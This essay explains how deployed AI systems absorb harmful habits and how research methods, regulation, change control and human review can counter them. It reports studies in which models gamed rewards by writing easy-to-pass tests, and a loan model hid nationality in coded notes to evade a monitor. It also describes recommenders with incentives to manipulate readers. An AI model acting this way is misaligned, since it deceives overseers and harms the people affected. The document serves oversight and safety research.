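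Researchers tested learners in a simple game. In each round, a learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately but gains a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the present should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced that result. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Copies that had recently cooperated were receiving the delayed points, so they scored well and were copied.

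Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process could favour a recommender that has made its readers more predictable. A company might accidentally create such a process by running ten versions for a month and keeping the one with the best figures. Even a simple Q-learning program that ignored future rewards kept cooperating in three of five trials, because its past and present choices were correlated.

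*Context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any changes a learner makes benefit a different learner. A chain of shops could similarly rotate managers between branches. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, although some small populations still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service.

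### Which path to cut

A *causal influence diagram* shows how a system's decision can affect its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an example in which a recommender chooses posts and its reward is the number of clicks:

Posts → Clicks

Posts → Opinion → Clicks

The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing people's opinions. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. This recommender can therefore have an incentive to change opinions. If the designer removes the arrow from Posts to Opinion when calculating the reward, that incentive disappears, but the direct path from posts to clicks remains.

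*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a training method. An ordinary system chooses the post *d* that maximises expected clicks given O(d), the opinion that the post produces. A system with a *path-specific objective* chooses the post that maximises expected clicks given O(d₀), the opinion that a default post *d₀* would have produced.

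Suppose a reader would click on a gardening post 30% of the time and on an inflammatory political post 28% of the time, but inflammatory posts would gradually anger her until she clicked on them 45% of the time. A system with an ordinary long-term objective would show her inflammatory posts, because 45% is higher than 30%. The path-specific objective holds her opinion at its default, so the system would compare 28% with 30% and show her gardening posts. If a news event had already made her angry, the system could still respond by showing her political posts, but it would gain nothing by changing her opinion.

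The same idea could apply to refunds. If a refund by itself adds 0.7 of a star, the retailer could subtract 0.7 from the rating of every refunded chat. The agent would then gain nothing by volunteering refunds or by paying refunds that customers were owed, so the returns policy would have to settle the owed ones. The 0.7 figure could also be wrong. If refunds tend to go to the angriest customers, the true effect might be 1.2 stars, and half a star of incentive would remain.

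Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a version of the simulated news service. Readers' preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing a system's incentive to change people therefore does not prevent it from changing them by accident. The experiment also helps to explain why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommender more accurate, which led to more drift.

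Path-specific objectives can also reduce performance by design. In another example, an agent can take a slow route to an ice cream for 1 point or a fast one for 10, but a person is blocking the fast route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get the 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the slow route and gets 1.

A more basic difficulty is that designers need to know what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions. Designers may also leave an arrow out of the diagram. If posts also change what a reader's friends tell her, but the diagram omits her friends, the system can still gain by influencing her through them. Kacianka and colleagues similarly warn that conclusions drawn from a causal model are always relative to that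 model.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Another way to remove the incentive to change the future is to train a system on only one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with approval from an overseer, who may be a person or another model. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is the weight on later rewards. MONA maximises only

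rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the step actually led to. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

Suppose a service agent learns to tell customers that a refund is impossible, then "make an exception" two messages later and get a five-star rating. Ordinary training would reward the false refusal because of the rating that followed. Under MONA, an overseer would have to approve the refusal on its own merits, and one who knew the returns policy would have no reason to do so.

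Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. In another experiment, a monitor checked a loan-screening model's notes for references to applicants' nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in coded notes and use it in the decision, while MONA did not.

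MONA can't prevent a bad action that is rewarded within one step. If customers rate each reply, a flattering reply or an unnecessary refund can still be rewarded immediately. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. If the overseer's approval starts to depend on results, the system can again learn tricks that take several steps.

MONA may also rule out good plans that no overseer understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer might have rejected it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They wrote this eighteen months before the break-in that led California to sue OpenAI.

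A company that uses MONA also has to be careful about how it chooses between finished versions. If it trains ten versions one step at a time and keeps the one with the highest profit after six months, it selects for the long-term effects that the training was meant to ignore, much as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

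## How should organisations and regulators supervise a system that keeps changing?

When an organisation approves a system, it approves the version it has examined. Suppose a bank's risk committee approves a lending model in January and the bank then retrains it every month. By December the bank is using the twelfth version, but the committee has examined only the first. If the bank released a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, a committee that took a week to examine one would finish 33 versions behind. An agent with a memory can change after every chat without anyone releasing a new version.

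European AI law and American medical device law both let a developer describe changes in advance and then make them without a new approval each time, provided they stay within agreed limits. This is a compromise between two stricter rules. Forbidding all changes after approval would leave the model out of date and its faults uncorrected, while requiring a new approval for every change would make monthly retraining impractical and discourage repairs. The compromise is a form of *change control*, a procedure that sets out beforehand which changes people may make to a system, how they must test them and who approves them.

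### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or decide who receives public benefits. Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of such loops and take measures against any that remain.

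This covers less than it seems to. It probably excludes self-fulfilling predictions that don't bias the system's outputs. It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits an agent with a memory, even if its weights stay fixed. It fits less well with a lending model that engineers refit by hand once a year, although such models are among the most familiar examples of feedback loops.

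A company may need data on people's race, religion or health to find a biased feedback loop, but data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets more providers and deployers use it to detect and correct bias, particularly where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must meet strict conditions and delete the data afterwards. Deployers don't have to use the data this way, so a bank that doesn't want to find bias in its system can still choose not to check for it.

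### When does a change need a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

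CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard it is to decide when a change counts as a substantial modification. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In the paper's example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, adding attendance records and video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

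Routine retraining is how a model absorbs a workplace's habits, though it looks the most harmless of these changes. When the model is retrained on the latest twelve months of applications, that data may include managers' reactions to the software's own rankings.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. Suppose a provider states that accuracy may differ between men and women by up to 2 percentage points. If retraining produces a difference of 5 points, the change falls outside the assessment, but it would have been within it if the provider had written 10 points. Providers of hiring and credit systems normally carry out the assessment themselves, so people outside the company might not question the 10-point limit until a regulator investigates. CERRE recommends official guidance with criteria, examples and, where possible, numerical thresholds.

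A well-written plan for one system can still miss how changes to it affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms on the ward. Suppose the first program rated 20% of patients as high-risk before an update and 12% after it. Out of every 1,000 patients, 80 would now have less sensitive alarms, although nobody had changed the alarm program. Somebody has to retest the alarms even if the update is accurate and within its plan.

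### Logs and monitoring

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a habit that develops slowly. If a hiring model began to mark down career breaks in January and an applicant complained in October, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs that showed the change, unless another law required it to keep them.

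Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. Providers must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify, but providers can report it only if someone discovers it.

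Good monitoring depends on information that may be available only to the deployer, such as which patients a hospital left untreated. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could usefully include the actions people took because of a prediction.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

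This exception could discourage companies from fixing systems that learn. A company that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 might retrain it for years and argue that its design has never changed, but redesigning the model to remove a feedback loop might bring it under the full rules.

The retailer's refund agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, so none of these duties apply to it. Any change control would be the retailer's own choice or a term of its contract with the provider.

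### A change plan for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply again for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release versions that follow the plan without applying again.

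Suppose a program checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. When the FDA authorises the program, it detects 90% of diseased eyes and clears 85% of healthy ones. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it once a year on new photographs. The manufacturer must test each version on 2,000 photographs never used for training, 400 of which show disease. To pass, a version must detect at least 90% of diseased eyes overall and at least 85% in every age group, and clear at least 85% of healthy eyes.

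A year later, the new version detects 368 of the 400 diseased eyes, or 92%, and clears 86% of the healthy ones. But among patients over 75, it detects only 66 of 80, or 82.5%, while the original detected 72. The manufacturer can't release the new version, even though it is better on average, but could collect more photographs of older patients and try again. If the manufacturer also wanted the program to detect glaucoma, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only damage from diabetes.

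The plan also has to specify who labels the new photographs. At a minimum, specialists who haven't seen the program's output should label the test photographs, so that the labels don't repeat its mistakes.

Small losses can add up over many releases. If each version is allowed to be 1 percentage point worse than the previous one, performance can fall 10 points over ten versions without any version failing. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised prevents this. Repeated attempts also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

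A plan can catch only the problems its tests measure, so OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have passed such tests. There is still little published evidence on how medical devices perform after several updates under these plans.

### Guidance for American banks

In 2011, American bank regulators published guidance on managing the risks of models, which they replaced in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. It also recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models, normally test each one before use, monitor it afterwards and name the people responsible at each stage. Banks should watch for conflicts of interest between the teams that build models and those that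 check them.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

One standard check compares a model's predictions with what happened. A lending model could pass this check by correctly predicting defaults that its own high interest rates helped cause, so the bank would also need a random holdout group of borrowers whose rates the model doesn't set.

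The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, covered in a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework creates no new requirements. It ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong, so a simple agent that can move money may need more supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

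Under the OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking, approving a system once may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that prompts, updates and vendors' changes can alter a system's behaviour, and that an agent becomes riskier if the bank gives it more authority, even if the model stays the same. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), examiners may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. By that standard, an unauthorised refund could count as a failure even if the customer deserved it.

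It is too early to tell what the framework will achieve. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that in October regulators were still asking banks how they limit, approve and audit agents' actions and how they would shut an agent down.

### Who owns the score?

Banks often name an owner for each model. For behaviour learned in use, naming an owner for each reward and proxy measure is at least as important, because many absorbed habits start with these measures. The owner of the refund agent's satisfaction score would write down what the score leaves out, such as the cost of refunds and the views of customers who give up halfway through a chat. They would also have to explain the score if it went wrong.

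Someone other than the engineers who change the score should approve the changes, preferably someone who gains nothing when the score rises. Requiring approval can slow down urgent fixes. Cursor, for example, changed Composer's reward after noticing that the model was avoiding edits, and waiting for a committee would have prolonged the problem. An organisation can let engineers make such fixes immediately and have the approver review them within a day or two.

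Managers' pay can also weaken supervision. Suppose, as before, that chats with a refund average 4.6 stars and other chats average 3.9. If the manager earns a bonus when the overall average reaches 4.1, the agent can reach that average by giving refunds in 29% of chats, with no other improvement in service. The manager would then have a financial reason not to look into the refunds. The retailer could instead pay him a fixed salary, or base the bonus on an independent review of a sample of chats.

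Bad targets can corrupt the records of people's work before any model learns from those records. In 2016 regulators fined the American bank Wells Fargo after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. A model trained to imitate the bank's most successful salespeople would have learned from some of those accounts.

Staff and customers often notice a model's bad habit before the person responsible for the score does, so they need a way to report it that doesn't go through that person. Under EU data protection law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can generally ask for a human to review it. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

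Few people use appeal routes, even when they work. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, and people probably appealed against the least justified ones. Even so, an organisation that waits for complaints is likely to miss many mistakes, so it also needs to check decisions that nobody has challenged.

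When the review finds a mistake, it should look for the score, record or instruction that rewarded the behaviour, and for anyone else the mistake affected. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the OCC's suggestions for remedying an AI error: identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independent verify that the work is complete. For the wrongly refused repairs, that would mean searching for every gift repair the agent refused, including those of people who believed the agent and never complained.

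### What interviews and audits have found

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on the responsible use of AI in industry. The interviewees' most common problems included a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs about performance and misaligned incentives. Their organisations mostly reacted to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended letting people at several levels of an organisation veto a project.

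These interviews show what practitioners found difficult, but they can't show whether a veto would have prevented harm. They also took place before companies widely used agents based on language models. An employee with a formal veto may still hesitate to use it against the product that funds her department.

Mandatory audits have a mixed record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the law.

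Record-keeping can also become a proxy measure. Chappidi and colleagues warn that employees may change how they work to satisfy or evade a system of records. If the retailer judged a supervisor by how many memory reviews she completed, she might start marking them complete without running any tests. The retailer could check for this by occasionally planting a misleading note in a copy of the memory and seeing whether she finds it.

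There is very little direct evidence on the most specific measures: a named owner for each score, a separate approver and regular memory reviews. Ideally, a study would compare similar companies with and without each one, and count how many harmful habits each group caught. Without such studies, the case for them rests on experience with other kinds of risk and on the experiments that show how the habits arise.

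### Change control for the refund agent

The retailer could run the same 1,000 test conversations every week, using a copy of the agent's memory so that the tests don't alter the original. Suppose the agent volunteered a refund in 4 of them when it was new. Because its answers vary, this count will change from week to week. If the retailer investigates whenever the count reaches 10, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 120 weeks. If the agent's true rate has risen to 2%, a single week's tests will detect the rise more than 99% of the time.

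| What happens | Immediate response | Who decides what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The weekly test finds 10 or more volunteered refunds | The agent can no longer volunteer refunds | Risk manager |
| Volunteered refunds reach £500 in a day | The software passes further ones to staff | Shift supervisor |
| Someone wants to change the score, the prompt or the agent's permissions | The retailer tests the change on a copy | Risk manager |
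| The provider announces a new model | The retailer reruns all the tests before switching | Risk manager |
| A sample of refusals includes a valid repair claim | The agent stops refusing that kind of claim | Head of complaints |

The £500 limit applies only to refunds that the returns policy does not require. Otherwise, a customer with a valid claim late in the day might have to wait because the agent had used up the limit on optional refunds that morning. The head of complaints decides about refusals because the risk manager may worry more about losing money than about turning customers away.

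Any shift supervisor can stop the agent without permission, but only the risk manager can restart it. A mistaken stop slows service for a few hours, while hesitating could do much more harm. This arrangement works only if someone else can answer customers. If the retailer has dismissed most of its service staff, the supervisor may be reluctant to stop the agent, so the retailer should rehearse a shutdown.

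As evidence, the retailer keeps the records it would need to rerun a past chat, including a weekly copy of the memory. It also keeps test results, the reasons for each approval and a record of every stop and restart. It should keep all of these for at least as long as a customer could bring a claim. The contract has to require the provider to announce new versions and keep old ones available for testing, because the retailer can't do either itself.

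### Do people really check each decision?

The AI Act and the OCC's framework both rely partly on human oversight. Critics argue that oversight becomes a formality when there are many decisions to review, and other fields provide good evidence for this. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but a doctor who is used to dismissing irrelevant warnings may also dismiss an important one.

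Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who reviews a mostly reliable agent is closer to the 1% condition.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

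The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable. The OCC likewise warns in its framework that approving actions in large numbers may undermine oversight, though this is a regulator's judgement, not a measurement.

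### Samples and automatic limits

Organisations can have people review a sample of decisions carefully while software limits what the agent can do in the rest. Suppose the retailer's agent refuses 10,000 requests a month and 1% of the refusals are wrong. Reviewing every refusal for 48 seconds would take about 133 hours. Reviewing a random 300 for ten minutes each would take 50 hours and have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

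Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a habit, but it doesn't help most of the people affected. The sample would contain about 3 of the 100 wrong refusals, whereas hurried reviewers who missed 30% of the mistakes would still correct 70. To correct more than 70 through sampling, the retailer has to use the sampled cases to find the rest, for example by searching for every refusal that mentions a gift.

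A random sample can also contain too few cases of a rare type. If only 2% of refusals concern gifts, a sample of 300 will include about six, so the retailer can draw 100 gift cases separately. Very rare errors are still likely to be missed. If one refusal in 10,000 causes a serious injury, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a case.

Automatic limits, such as the payment check that Ma and colleagues tested, apply to every case and aren't subject to fatigue. But they cover only what their designers thought to count. A cap on refunds, for example, protects the retailer's money but doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

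A Swedish trial suggests that concentrating human attention on the riskiest cases can work. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on about 80,000 women who had mammograms. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For half the women, software decided whether one or two radiologists were needed and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual method.

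At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that people can stop looking at most cases. The method also depends on the software's estimates of risk. If a model has absorbed a habit of underrating one group's risk, it will direct reviewers away from that group, so some of the cases they review should always be chosen at random.

For routine decisions that are easy to reverse, such as small refunds, checking a sample and setting limits on the model is probably better than asking someone to approve each one. Where a single mistake can do permanent harm, as when a hospital withholds radiotherapy, someone with enough time and authority to disagree with the model should consider each case. If the hospital has too few doctors for that, it should let the model influence fewer decisions.
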